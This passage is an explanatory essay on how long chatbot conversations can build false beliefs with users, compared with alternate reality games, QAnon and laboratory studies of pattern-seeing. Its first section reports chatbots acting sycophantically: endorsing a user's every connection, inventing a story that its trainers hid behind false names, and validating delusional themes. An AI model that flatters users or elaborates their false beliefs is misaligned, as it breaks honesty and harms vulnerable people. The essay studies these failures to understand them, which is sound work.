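# How chatbots and users build false beliefs together, and what alternate reality games show about it

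## Alternate reality games, false pattern-seeing and long chatbot conversations

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that writes replies to what a person types. Some people talk with one for weeks, over hundreds or thousands of messages, and some of them come to believe something false, such as that the chatbot is conscious or that the physical world is a simulation. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long conversation in which statements of false belief grow and persist. The term is not a diagnosis of the person.

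Many of the steps in these conversations look harmless. A belief can grow over hundreds of turns even though, presumably, no single message would have persuaded anyone of it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who began by asking for career advice. The conversation later turned to spiritual life and romance, with repeated references to "divinity" and "goddess", and the user went on to plan a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a first-person account, describes a slower change. Over months, ChatGPT endorsed every connection the writer drew, from neuroscience to game theory to indigenous knowledge, and the writer gradually came to feel essential to humanity's survival.

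Game designers have known about a similar problem since 2001. An alternate reality game (ARG) runs through ordinary media and places, presents its story as real and has players piece that story together from scattered cues. A cue is a partial or ambiguous piece of information that invites a further step. Players regularly find meaning in accidental details and build false theories that no designer intended.

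### False belief, delusion and "AI psychosis"

Everyone holds some false beliefs, but psychiatrists distinguish delusions partly by how firmly a person holds them. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis places unusual ideas on a scale of conviction from 1 to 100 percent and reserves "delusion" for the top of the scale. At 99 percent, the person still has a little doubt that a clinician can work with. Girgis adds that most people, if not all, hold some unusual ideas with less conviction.

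How serious a delusion is probably depends on more than conviction. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, draw on older clinical work that also uses preoccupation and distress to distinguish a clinically serious delusion from a passing odd idea. This matters for chatbots because a conversation that fills several hours a day could make a person more preoccupied, whether or not it strengthens their conviction. Chat logs are a poor measure of all three. Mehta and colleagues label messages that appear to endorse something impossible or highly implausible, and they warn that the label describes a message's content, not the writer's clinical state.

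"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis. Psychosis can involve delusions, hallucinations, disorganized behavior or disorganized speech. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues examined 17 reported cases and found clear signs of delusional belief but no hallucinations or disordered thought. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), which Morrin co-wrote, concludes that the term overstates the clinical picture. The term has some basis, since on Girgis's definition a delusion alone counts as a psychotic symptom. But the press also applies it to people whose convictions no clinician has assessed.

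### The Beast

The Beast was the first alternate reality game, according to its entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (*Beast, The*). A small team at Microsoft built it in 2001 to promote Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence*. The team wanted many people to solve it together over the internet and piece together its story from fragments. They kept the game secret so that players could discover it for themselves.

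According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2001*, the way into the game was a credit in a trailer for the film, which appeared on April 9. The credit listed a "sentient machine therapist" called Jeanine Salla, and people who searched for her name found a set of websites from a future full of robots. Odd notches in the trailer's "SUMMER 2001" lettering encoded a telephone number. Callers heard a recording that addressed them as "my child" and gave the name of a website. Someone guessed that they should email "mother" at that site, and the reply contained another riddle. Warner Bros. told people who asked that it had not created the game. One of the film's television commercials flashed the words "This is not a game" in red letters.

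Players called the people behind all this the puppet masters, and the term now covers anyone who runs an ARG from behind the scenes and adjusts it to what players do. Elan Lee, the lead designer, had planned a three-month schedule that included puzzles he expected nobody to solve without help. An online group of players called the Cloudmakers solved all the puzzles on the first day. The game researcher McGonigal, in *A Real Little Game*, counts nearly 8,000 members in that group. Sean Stewart, the lead writer, followed the players' progress on their message boards but was proud that the team never posted there, according to Game Developer's *The Birth of ARGs*. After a week, the team threw out its plans and wrote new material based on what the players were finding and which threads they liked.

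The team mistakenly used the same stock photograph for two minor characters. Players noticed and suspected that one of the two was secretly a robot. The next update introduced the "step-self", a robot double that stays at home with the family while the original travels, which made the players' false theory true inside the fiction.

That episode involved both apophenia and co-construction. Apophenia is seeing meaningful connections between unrelated things, as the players did when they read a plot into a clerical slip. The game designer Reed Berkowitz uses the term guided apophenia for hinting at a conclusion so that people find it themselves in random material. Co-construction is the building of a story or belief by two parties who each add to what the other has said. The players supplied the robot, the puppet masters supplied a reason for it, and neither had the finished idea beforehand.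 McGonigal argues that the players performed belief, acting as if the fiction were real while knowing that it was not. The game was set in the year 2142, and nothing in the episode shows that the players were deluded.

### How a chatbot continues a conversation

A chatbot has no puppet master who watches the message boards and knows which theories are wrong. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a reply, the model predicts a token from the text in its context window (the text it can process at once), adds the token to that text and predicts again. The context window holds the developers' standing instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies.

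Chatbot self-influence is the tendency of a chatbot's earlier statements in a conversation to shape its later ones. A chatbot draws on whatever the transcript presents as its own earlier replies, even if another model wrote them. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models a ready-made conversation of 116 turns in which a different model had written the chatbot's replies, and nothing in the transcript's format allowed the five to distinguish those replies from their own.

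In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at *The New York Times*, asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, point out that these are stock names from textbook examples. When Roose asked for surnames, the chatbot generated Smith, Jones and Lee, with a short anecdote about each person. Roose then wrote that the companies' websites did not list them and asked whether the names were real. The chatbot replied that the trainers used false names to hide their identities from it. Three reasonable questions had turned placeholder names into a story about a minor conspiracy, because each follow-up took the previous answer for granted. Once a text assumes that the trainers have secrets, its most plausible continuation is more about those secrets.

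The original ChatGPT could process only 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, so after a handful of exchanges it could no longer use the start of a conversation. Nicholls and colleagues report that some current models accept more than a million tokens. Several systems also have a memory that carries details between conversations, so a theory from one week can reappear in a new chat the next. They argue that delusions of this kind could not have taken their present form without such continuity. That is plausible, though a long history does not make every model more likely to support a delusion. In their experiment, two of the five models responded more cautiously as the delusional material accumulated.

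Training also affects which continuations are likely. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people score samples of its replies, then adjust the model towards the replies that score well. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain that these scorers, like everyone else, enjoy hearing that they are right, so they can reward validation even when it is inaccurate or bad for the user in the long run. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model after about a week because it was sycophantic, and, as Roine and colleagues note, the company partly blamed its use of user feedback in training.

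Some of these properties belong to a single reply (the turn level), and others only to a whole conversation or series of conversations (the trajectory level). Whether a reply is accurate or flattering is a turn-level question. A reviewer who graded each reply separately could pass every one and miss influence that builds up across them. Suppose that every turn brings a suggestive message that pushes a belief by 1, and that a fixed share of the accumulated push survives to the next turn. If half survives, the total levels off at 2. If nine tenths survives, it levels off at 10, though no message pushed harder than 1. These numbers are only an illustration, but Mehta and colleagues build their statistical model on the same idea, that influence accumulates when the effect of one delusional message lasts longer than the time until the next.

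How often pushes arrive and how quickly they fade may depend on conversational features, which are properties of the chatbot or its interface that make some moves easy. Researchers call these "affordances". Examples include memory, closing offers that propose a next step at the end of a reply, and personas such as the butler-like "Lawrence", with whom Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, believed he had founded a new kind of mathematics.

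### Three explanations of the escalation

Much public discussion blames the chatbot's agreement. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that agreeableness is the main way the models' design contributes to the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still mislead this user using only true statements, by selecting the ones that confirm what the user already suspects. If agreement drives the escalation, a chatbot that disagreed at the right moments should prevent most spirals, whoever the user was. But what counts as agreement is not fully settled. Nicholls and colleagues cite a distinction by Jain and colleagues (2025) between open praise and a quieter mirroring of the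 user's view of the world, and a developer could remove the praise and leave the mirroring.

Another possible explanation is that many of the people affected would have become ill anyway, and the chatbot only supplied the content of their delusions. Long before chatbots, people had delusions about radios, satellites and implanted chips, none of which could agree with them. Girgis thinks that chatbots generally reinforce ideas in people who already have a disorder, a predisposition or a raised level of conviction. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study of Vanderbilt University Medical Center records, which found that AI psychosis was rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. If this explanation is right, changing how chatbots respond would help only a little.

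Prior vulnerability doesn't easily explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness but came to believe, within weeks of talking to ChatGPT, that he was trapped in a false universe. He may have had a vulnerability nobody had noticed, but one could say that about every case. If "vulnerable" includes anyone who already thinks a strange idea is 60 percent likely to be true, which is one of Girgis's examples, the explanation becomes very hard to refute.

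Dohnány and colleagues locate the cause in the exchange between user and chatbot. In what they call bidirectional belief amplification, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates and extends it, and the user becomes more certain and makes a stronger statement, which then shapes the chatbot's next reply. They compare the result to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) similarly describes the Torres case as an increasingly elaborate picture of reality that developed between Torres and the chatbot. If this is right, testing the chatbot alone or examining the person alone would predict the outcome poorly, and the length of the conversation would matter a good deal.

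These explanations overlap. Dohnány and colleagues include sycophancy and prior vulnerability in their loop, so evidence that either one matters does not refute their account. The exchange is a separate explanation only if it has effects that a chatbot's agreeableness and a person's susceptibility, added together, would not produce. One such effect may be the chatbot's influence on itself. If a delusional theme keeps returning in the replies after the user has dropped it, agreement with the user's latest message cannot be the reason. The cleanest test would be to vary a chatbot's behavior and see who becomes deluded, but Mehta and colleagues rightly call that unethical, so researchers have to work with logs, records, simulations and milder experiments.

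Few sources compare ARGs and chatbot delusions directly, so evidence from games bears on this dispute mostly by inference. One comparison came from ChatGPT itself. Futurism's *Down the Rabbit Hole* describes a user who put skeptical questions to ChatGPT about a secret archival log it had produced, and ChatGPT reclassified the log as a fictional framework in line with "ARG aesthetics". Roine and colleagues compare chatbots with improvised theatre and live role-play, where performers accept and add to what a partner offers but also resist each other. They find little such resistance in chatbots. Chatbot conversations most resemble The Beast when the chatbot takes up a person's guess and builds on it, as the puppet masters did with the photograph. They are less alike in audience and duration. Cloudmakers shared their theories with thousands of other players, and the game was over by July 2001,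 according to the players' archive, Unfiction's *A.I. Web Game*. A person alone with a chatbot may have no other readers, and the conversation can continue until that person stops typing.

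## What designers and players of alternate reality games reported

Much of the evidence about false theories in ARGs comes from the people who built the games. They knew the intended answer, so they could tell when players had it wrong. But they usually wrote from memory, and presumably they remember the stories that are fun to tell. Their accounts can show that players build false theories, but not how often.

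### Scraps of wood on a basement floor

Berkowitz (2021), in *QAnon resembles the games I design*, describes an early game that sent players into a basement to look for a clue. The clue was obvious, so Berkowitz expected no trouble. But three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The players were sure this was the puzzle and refused to go on until they had solved it. They took some tools lying nearby as a sign that the clue was behind the wall and that they needed the tools to reach it. They were picking up crowbars when the game's staff redirected them.

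Berkowitz calls them normal people whose assumptions were logical and completely wrong. That seems fair, because designers put most of the odd things in a game there on purpose, so a player who treats an arrow as a message is usually right. The tools then looked like more evidence, but they were evidence only if the arrow was a clue. Each step was reasonable given the one before it. The players had, as Berkowitz puts it, created a clue in their minds, and this felt the same to them as finding one, so they could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

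In the basement, the staff stopped the sequence early. If designers respond differently, it can become a loop. A player reads something into an ambiguous cue, the designer reacts to that reading, and the reaction makes the player more confident in it. The player can then fit the next ambiguous cue into that reading more easily.

This loop occurred at least once in Lonelygirl15, a web series with an ARG attached. Hon (2020), in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon*, quotes one of its writers, Josh Fialkov, on a hurried location shoot in which a production assistant strayed into the background of a long selfie shot. The crew didn't notice, but fans did, and they became convinced that the character was in danger. When the character later turned out to be part of the story's evil conspiracy, fans cited the same footage as proof that she had been working with the villains all along. They credited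 themselves with foresight even though they had first used the footage to support a different theory. Fialkov adds that the writers used to merge fan theories into the plot, and that this made the fans more engaged.

The reaction can come from someone other than a designer. McGonigal invited Elan Lee, the lead designer of The Beast, to play the Go Game, in which teams roam a city, receive missions by phone and meet hired actors known as plants. Lee's team found a pile of junk in a parking lot beside a handwritten sign that read "Assembly Required". The junk had nothing to do with the game, but they spent twenty minutes trying to put it together. A plant happened to appear when they reached what they thought was the right arrangement, and they were delighted, thinking they had solved the puzzle. Later they sat chanting and humming in front of a man they mistook for another plant, waiting for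 the spiritual guidance that a clue had promised. The man had no idea what was going on and did nothing, and the team concluded that the lesson was patience.

A coincidence seemed to confirm one of these theories, and so did the lack of any reaction for the other. Lee was misled even though he knew as well as anyone how such games work. His mistake was understandable, because the Go Game includes missions that require players to treat any stranger or object as a possible part of the game.

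### Steering players back or rewriting the plot

A designer who sees players following a false theory can steer them back to the plot or change the plot to include the theory. Berkowitz had little choice but to steer his players back, because crowbars were involved. In less urgent cases, the drawback of steering is that an open correction reminds everyone that they are playing a game.

Hon was the lead designer of Perplex City, a long-running ARG that ended with a hunt for a treasure worth $200,000. Its players sometimes became convinced that a wrong solution was right, and a few puzzles were broken and had no solution. Video game developers could have issued an update, but a public correction in an ARG would have broken the shared pretense that the story was real. The team therefore tried hard not to edit its websites and wrote new storylines around the problem instead. They would say "It's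 like we did it on purpose" when a repair worked out especially well.

But rewriting is expensive too. Cryptic messages in Perplex City often sent players after false leads, and they ignored entire story arcs in the meantime. Sales of physical puzzle cards paid for the game, and the story had to keep pace with the release of the cards. If players took too long to find the treasure, the company might run out of money. Hon's team partly solved this by making the final location the solution to several very hard puzzles, so that they could add clues online whenever players were stuck. This let them steer the players without stepping out of the story.

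The makers of The Beast could use the "step-self" to turn a mistake into a correct theory because they decided what was true in their own fiction. No one can do that for a theory about the real world. If a chatbot or any other conversation partner uses the same technique, taking up a mistaken idea about physics or somebody's destiny and adding to it, the idea becomes more elaborate but stays mistaken.

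### The puppet master problem

Players called the designers "puppet masters", which suggests more control than the designers had. McGonigal (2008), in *The Puppet Master Problem*, points out that the name describes how players liked to think of the relationship. She is writing about games with real-world missions, where players go exactly where the instructions send them and carry out the tasks they find there. By convention, they can't ask the hidden designers questions during the game. McGonigal argues that the designers' control, though very strict in principle, breaks down because players decide what the instructions mean.

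She learned this in January 2002, when she was lead writer for an early Go Game with eighty players in a San Francisco park. Shortly before the start, a colleague livened up the welcome message with a line saying it was time to "drop your pants and dance", which was meant only as a greeting. Half a dozen players undid their belts and started dancing. Others saw them and concluded that this must be the first mission, and soon most of the players were dancing in their underwear and photographing each other as proof. The designers were already in hiding and could only watch. The later dancers had better evidence than the first ones, in a sense, since they could see other people acting on the same interpretation, but those people knew no more than they did.

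I Love Bees, a 2004 ARG on which McGonigal also worked, was a much larger example. Its website displayed 210 pairs of GPS coordinates, each with a time of day, and a countdown to August 24, but no instructions. More than 600,000 people were following the game online, and for two weeks players tried to work out what the coordinates meant. Some projected them onto maps of the sky to look for constellations. A large group made anagrams out of the names of the cities. Of the players who visited the sites, some reported that all the coordinates pointed to Chinese restaurants, while others said mailboxes, video game stores or public libraries. Eventually most players decided they should just turn up and wait. At the appointed times, payphones rang, and callers who answered a question correctly heard part of a radio drama.

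The wrong theories about the coordinates did little harm, because the ringing phones showed players what the coordinates were for. The players' preparation had a more lasting effect. They had come with cameras, laptops and large groups of friends, ready for far more than the designers had planned to ask of them, and the designers rewrote the missions accordingly over the following twelve weeks. Players had been taking photographs, so the designers asked for costumes and staged rescues. Some had begun to bring musical instruments, so the designers had them play music over the payphones with people in other cities. Players had also wrongly decided that clusters of coordinates in one city were a challenge to the other cities, and the designers made this true by scheduling cities against each other.

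McGonigal describes the players as directing the designers to direct them better. She has a reason to stress the players' role, because she was a puppet master herself and is answering critics who found the puppet masters' power perverse or dangerous. But her account of the coordinates does not depend on her memory alone, since the players' message board kept more than 3,000 posts of speculation, much of it written before anyone knew the answer.

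This matters for the dispute about chatbots because neither the designers nor the players planned the dancing. It would have been hard to predict from the welcome message in San Francisco alone, or from the personalities of the eighty players alone. Long chatbot conversations may also have outcomes that are hard to predict from the chatbot or the user alone, although an afternoon in a park can only suggest this.

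### The comparison with QAnon

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous online posts by "Q", supposedly a top-secret government operative. Its followers believe that a cabal of Satan-worshiping child abusers runs the United States, and that Donald Trump was working secretly against it. Several ARG designers thought they recognized their own methods in QAnon.

In Berkowitz's example of Q's hints, several posts stated that members of the ruling class identify themselves through symbols, and Q suggested searching for owls and for skulls with horns. Rock stars often make the sign of the horns, and many of their videos show cattle skulls, so anyone who looked was certain to find something. This is guided apophenia, because Q told people what to look for in a place where chance would supply it, and they made the discovery themselves. Berkowitz thinks it works so well because people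 who have made the connection themselves feel that the conclusion is their own. The designers offered this claim from professional experience, but psychologists can test it in the laboratory.

Followers also learned to search ordinary messages for code. Some of them read a tweet by James Comey, a former director of the FBI, as a hidden warning of an attack on a school's fund-raising event. They called the police, the school and the FBI. The organizers canceled the event because they were afraid that believers would turn up to guard it. In Berkowitz's account, the followers had invented a danger and then "saved" the children from it. A believer could easily take the cancellation as a sign that the threat had been real.

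Both designers also explain how QAnon differs from a game. In a game, apophenia leads players away from the plot, and the designers scramble to bring them back. The puzzles have real solutions, and solving one reveals new material and moves the story forward. QAnon has no script or solution to bring its followers back to. Games also end. Berkowitz describes designers coming out to take a bow and answer the players' questions, whereas Q's posts dwindled to nothing.

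Individual claims in such theories can fail, even though the theories have no solution. The New Atlantis' *Reality Is Just a Game Now* describes a believer in Pizzagate, an earlier and related theory, who took a rifle to a Washington pizza restaurant in 2016 to rescue children he thought were imprisoned there. He was shocked to find that the building had no basement. But no right answer would end the search, and a follower whose theory fails can move on to the next one.

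Hon is more cautious than Berkowitz about the comparison as a whole. He says QAnon is not an ARG and only "pushes the same buttons". He also points out that Perplex City had a timetable and a payroll, and that players who misread a message could wreck both. QAnon had neither, as far as Hon knows, so misreadings did it no harm and kept followers busy. He quotes another designer, Dan Hon, as saying that ARG players always get through material faster than designers can produce it. QAnon did not have this limit because any existing news story or video could count as a clue, and followers could add their own. A chatbot does not have it either, since it can write new material as fast as a user asks for it.

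The most important difference between QAnon and ARGs is probably that QAnon is presented as true. ARG players may gather in crowds, but Berkowitz says they do not report fictional crimes to the police. QAnon followers have done so, and some took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In Berkowitz's view, people must agree to play, and using the same techniques without that agreement is manipulation.

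These arguments all rest on the resemblance between QAnon and ARGs. Hon says that he is neither an expert on QAnon nor a scholar of conspiracy theories. He also gives a lot of weight to the fact that authorities have repeatedly given people good reason to distrust them, which has little to do with games. Davies (2022), in *The Gamification of Conspiracy*, analyzes QAnon as an ARG and draws extensively on press coverage. None of these writers measured whether the game-like features made anyone more likely to believe. The New Atlantis concedes that ARG designers, who work with hidden connections for a living, may be seeing clues where there are none, but it then takes the comparison much further.

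### Speculation outside the game

Hon, who moderated the Cloudmakers mailing list for players of The Beast, reports that a few members suggested using the group's skills to find out who was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, which happened a few months after the game ended. He says the community and its moderators quickly shut the idea down, after a brief, intense discussion, as impractical, insensitive and very dangerous. He calls "completely false" the well-known story that players tried to "solve" the attacks because they could no longer tell fiction from reality.

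Hon was in a position to know, but he also had a reputation to defend, both his own and that of the group he helped run. Even so, the part of the story he confirms is evidence that people overrated a game's methods, not that they confused fiction with reality. They wanted to use those methods to investigate a real crime, and they knew that the attacks had happened. McGonigal describes the same tendency more generally, in fans who approached unsolved crimes and the prevention of terrorism as though they were games. She too denies that these fans confused games with reality.

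The Cloudmakers had a rule that may have helped. Every message to the list needed a label in its subject line, and members could post any unfounded theory as long as they marked it "SPEC", for speculation. Hon contrasts this with r/findbostonbombers, an essentially unmoderated Reddit forum that tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 and became a standard example of online detective work gone wrong. He thinks that speculation can come to be accepted as fact if people repeat it often enough without such labels. The contrast is suggestive, but the two groups differed in many other ways, including that the Cloudmakers had never set out to find a real murderer.

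Hon has been the subject of such theories himself. In 2011, his company made an online treasure hunt for a BBC television series about mathematics, which used the life cycle of cicadas to illustrate prime numbers. Six months later, an anonymous group called Cicada 3301 began to publish very difficult codebreaking puzzles. In a later video interview, Hon called the timing a big coincidence. When the interviewer suggested that he would be a candidate to be behind the group, Hon agreed, but pointed out that his company normally made such games for money. Both knew that the conversation was in fun, but some commenters took the theory seriously, and the puzzle's makers could do nothing about viewers who had never agreed to play.

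### Performed belief

If ARG players merely pretend to believe, false belief in games may have little to do with false belief in chatbot conversations. This is the main objection to comparing the two, and McGonigal made the best case for it long before anyone did so. When she lectured about The Beast, people told her that its players were behaving as if they were mentally ill, and one colleague called such games "schizophrenia machines". McGonigal replies that the players were performing belief. She adds that they longed for the game to be real even though they knew it could not be, and she calls this the Pinocchio effect, after the puppet who wanted to be a real boy.

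Her evidence is what the players did when the illusion broke. Two weeks into The Beast, one player looked up who had registered the game's web addresses and posted a list of 22 sites, only six of which anyone had found by following clues. Most players objected and asked each other not to look behind the wizard's curtain. Some kept listing only the sites that the story had led them to. If they had sincerely believed in the game's world, they would have had no reason to avoid seeing how it was made.

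Lee's team also created an email account in the name of a Microsoft executive and leaked hints to its password, hoping that players would break in and find clues. The designers could see that several players got in, but none of those players acted on what they found or mentioned it to the others. Lee supposes that they thought they had accidentally done something real and backed off. In another incident, players of The Beast called a number from the game and reached a live person who said he was a security guard. No live person had ever answered before, so they first thought they had disturbed a stranger, but he was part of the game.

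McGonigal compares the worry about ARG players with the old story that the first cinema audiences ran from a film of an approaching train. Most film scholars now reject that story and think the audiences were knowingly playing along. ARG players' enthusiastic statements may also be part of playing along, so taking them literally could be a mistake.

Her argument is limited because it mainly concerns the Cloudmakers, the most organized of more than a million players, and much of her information about their state of mind comes from the designers. The Beast was also unusually easy to disbelieve. Its lead writer, Sean Stewart, liked to remind her that it had killer robots and sentient houses.

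Players who only pretend to believe a game's story can still be wrong about which parts of the world belong to the game, and the theory of performed belief does not cover this kind of false belief. In another Go Game, a hotel worker in San Francisco asked four players whether he could help, and they took him for a plant. He at first declined to get them to the overpass they had to reach, but they persisted because plants sometimes pretended to be reluctant. Eventually he let them out through an exit reserved for employees. They learned of their mistake only afterwards, when they praised the actor to McGonigal, who had written the game and knew that it had no such actor. These players knew that they were not superheroes, but they sincerely believed that the hotel worker was part of the game. They treated his refusal as confirmation, and their mistake got them the exit they needed. Lee's team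 made the same sort of error with the pile of junk.

### Sanningen om Marika

The best evidence that players do not always just pretend comes from *Sanningen om Marika* ("The Truth About Marika"), a 2007 Swedish production. The public broadcaster Sveriges Television (SVT) made it with The Company P, a small firm with a background in live role-play. *Broadcast Culture Meets Role-Playing Culture* (Denward and Waern, 2008), a study supported by both companies, reports that the partners had rather different aims. SVT wanted to invite the audience of a television drama to step into the fiction. The Company P wanted a game in which outside reality would begin to intervene, and it hoped to lead participants to question present-day society.

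The production combined an openly fictional five-part television thriller about a missing person with a game that was presented as the truth behind the thriller. From July 2007, an actress calling herself Adrijanna toured Sweden and told people that her friend Maria had really disappeared and that the series used Maria's story. Her website, Conspirare, recruited people to search for Maria and became the center of the game. SVT played a broadcaster that doubted Adrijanna's story at first and gradually came to believe it.

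After each episode, SVT broadcast a studio debate about whether Maria existed. Kocher, Denward and Waern report in *Sanningen om Marika* that the program looked live, but the producers had recorded it a day earlier, in up to five takes. The host was well known from real current affairs debates. Some guests, including a psychologist and a police spokesperson, appeared in their actual professions alongside actors such as the one who played Maria's foster mother. The debate averaged 162,000 viewers, compared with 219,000 for the drama. It carried no disclaimer. The production team had argued about adding one, and one of the directors had asked who would want to watch the debate if it had a disclaimer.

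The websites disclosed the fiction more openly. Conspirare had a very explicit fiction marker, which is a sign that something is fiction. A pop-up window warned visitors that the site was "part of a fictional creation" and had only one rule, "pretend that it is real". They had to click OK to show that they had understood. *On the Edge of Reality* (Waern and Denward, 2009) reports that the window appeared on a person's first two visits and again after a period of absence. The agreement that people accepted when they signed up had similar wording.

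Waern and Denward ran an online survey at the end of the game, and 385 people responded. One question asked them to choose a single answer describing how they had perceived the production. The most common answer, chosen by 30%, was "I thought that it was real". Another 29% had not thought it was real, 17% said they made no distinction between truth and fiction, and 24% had pretended it was real, which was the answer the designers would have liked.

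The number of respondents who thought it was real is uncertain. Waern and Denward count 77, which implies that about 257 of the 385 respondents answered the question. But Kocher and colleagues print the same percentages with a total of 124 answers, which would mean only about 37 believers. Neither report explains the difference. If 77 is correct, believers made up a fifth of all respondents even assuming that everyone who skipped the question had seen through the fiction.

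It is also unclear how long they believed. Some comments come from viewers who thought the debate was real until they went online and saw the pop-up, perhaps the same evening. Other participants learned the truth only when the game ended. Both groups could truthfully choose the same answer. The survey opened on SVT's website four days before the game ended, so some people answered while the rule to pretend still applied, and dedicated players may have answered in character. Waern and Denward suspect that a few respondents still believed in Maria when they filled in the survey. One of these wrote that Maria would probably not have come forward without SVT's help, but that could just as well be a player staying in character.

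Some respondents were angry, which is hard to explain if they had just been pretending to believe. One wrote only "BLOODY DISGUSTING LIARS". Another said that many people had spent a lot of time and money trying to find Maria in reality, and asked whether the producers were going to compensate them. The survey therefore shows that some people sincerely believed.

The survey is much weaker evidence of how common it was to feel cheated. The respondents chose to take part, and feeling cheated could have made a person more or less likely to answer. About 400 people were active on Conspirare, and 70% of the respondents used the site at least once a week, so Waern and Denward consider the sample fairly representative of active participants. They may be right, but the survey doesn't show what ordinary television viewers thought.

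To check whether people believed the story because they had missed the disclaimers, Waern and Denward emailed 100 respondents and asked how they had understood the rule "pretend that it is real". Only 20 replied, and most people who had disliked the production had not left an address. The largest group, many of them experienced role-players, had read the rule as a sign that this was a game, and most of them found it reassuring. A fairly large group thought SVT was using it to try to avoid responsibility. Others had missed the rule.

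A few people had seen both the rule and the disclaimers and believed anyway. One mentioned previous experience of unreliable people in authority, and had wanted the story to be true so that Sweden would wake up. This person had felt very bad until it became clear that the story was fiction. Another still believed that "the others", people in the story who live hidden from society, exist. These are only a couple of emails, but they suggest that a disclaimer is of little use to someone who already distrusts the institution that issued it, or who has strong personal reasons to want the story to be true. That fits the explanation of chatbot delusions that stresses what a person brings to the conversation.

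Waern and Denward put much of the blame on the design. The openly fictional drama made the second layer look more real by comparison. That layer used facts wherever possible, and when fans found facts that could have contradicted it, the producers often worked them into the story. Even people who knew that some of it was fiction had trouble telling which parts were.

The rule to pretend made this worse, because the moderators applied it to nearly everything on Conspirare. During one event, a participant looked up the registration number of a van that, in the story, belonged to a sinister surveillance company, and found that The Company P owned it. A moderator deleted his finding as "boring dead-end information" and locked the thread. When somebody asked about the pop-up, a moderator answered that SVT had forced the site to add a disclaimer when it moved to SVT's server, and that the disclaimer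 had nothing to do with their cause. An experienced player would have understood both replies as polite requests to keep pretending. A newcomer who had not accepted the rule would probably have taken them at face value, and in the second reply the moderator was telling that newcomer to disregard the clearest sign on the site that the story was fiction.

The other participants added to the effect. Conspirare was full of discussions, reports from live events and emotional responses to Adrijanna's blog, while the disclaimer was a single dry, impersonal pop-up. Some people trusted the community over the disclaimer, but the community consisted largely of people who had agreed to pretend. To anyone who had missed or mistrusted the warning, their performed belief looked exactly like sincere belief, so it served as evidence. McGonigal's account of performed belief can be right about these players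 even if their performance deceived others. A chatbot that stays in character might similarly mislead a user who does not know that it is playing a character or has stopped keeping that in mind.

The Company P had developed its methods in two earlier role-playing games, with 12 and 30 participants, who all signed up in advance and knew what they were joining. Waern and Denward argue that when anyone can join without knowing it is a game, the same collective pretense makes it look real. They conclude that the problem was most likely closely related to the lack of a forum where players could discuss the game as a game, since people who trusted the community would have believed what it said there. Several players had asked for such a forum.

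This is plausible, but SVT ran only one version of the production, so it can't be compared with a version that had no moderation or had a separate forum. There was also a partial substitute, since viewers exposed the game several times with what Waern and Denward call rather convincing proof. Some of this happened on SVT's own discussion forum, where anyone could read it.

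## Laboratory experiments on seeing patterns and finding answers oneself

The comparison between games and chatbot delusions depends on two psychological claims. The first is that some people, or people in some states of mind, easily see patterns that are not there. The second is that an answer feels truer to people when they find it themselves than when someone tells them. Psychologists have tested both claims with coin tosses, grainy pictures and scrambled words, and the evidence is weaker than the game designers' confidence suggests.

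### Klaus Conrad and the word "apophenia"

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined *Apophänie* in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. He used it to mean an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. Conrad was writing about patients, and people only later applied the word to gamblers and puzzle fans.

In Conrad's account, the feeling comes before the idea. He called the earliest stage the "trema", after an actor's nerves before going on stage. *Making sense of "senseless actions" in relation to criminal insanity* describes patients at this stage as sensing that something around them has changed, but not yet drawing any delusional conclusion. Neutral events and remarks take on a special meaning, often one that concerns the patient. The tension can grow into a sense of impending doom. Conrad called the next stage apophany.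 As *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains, the delusional meaning arrives as a revelation, an "Aha-Erlebnis" (aha experience), and the dread lifts.

Some people who have had delusions describe something similar. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, cite the philosopher Rob Sips, who recalled an "accelerating stream" of aha moments that wrecked his view of the world. They also cite the mathematician John Nash. When asked why he had believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, Nash replied that these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did", so he took them seriously.

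Neither man could know whether the feeling caused the belief or just accompanied it. To find out, an experimenter has to produce the state of mind or the aha moment and see whether belief follows.

### Loss of control

In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) proposed that people who cannot control their situation compensate by seeing order in it. In one of their six experiments, some participants tried to identify a concept while receiving feedback unrelated to their answers, and a comparison group did the task without feedback. Each participant then looked at 24 grainy pictures and said whether each contained an image and, if so, what it was. Twelve pictures did contain a faint image. The experimenters had used software to remove the image from the other twelve.

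Almost everyone saw the real images. People who had received the random feedback reported seeing an average of 5.2 images in the twelve empty pictures, compared with 3.5 for the other group.

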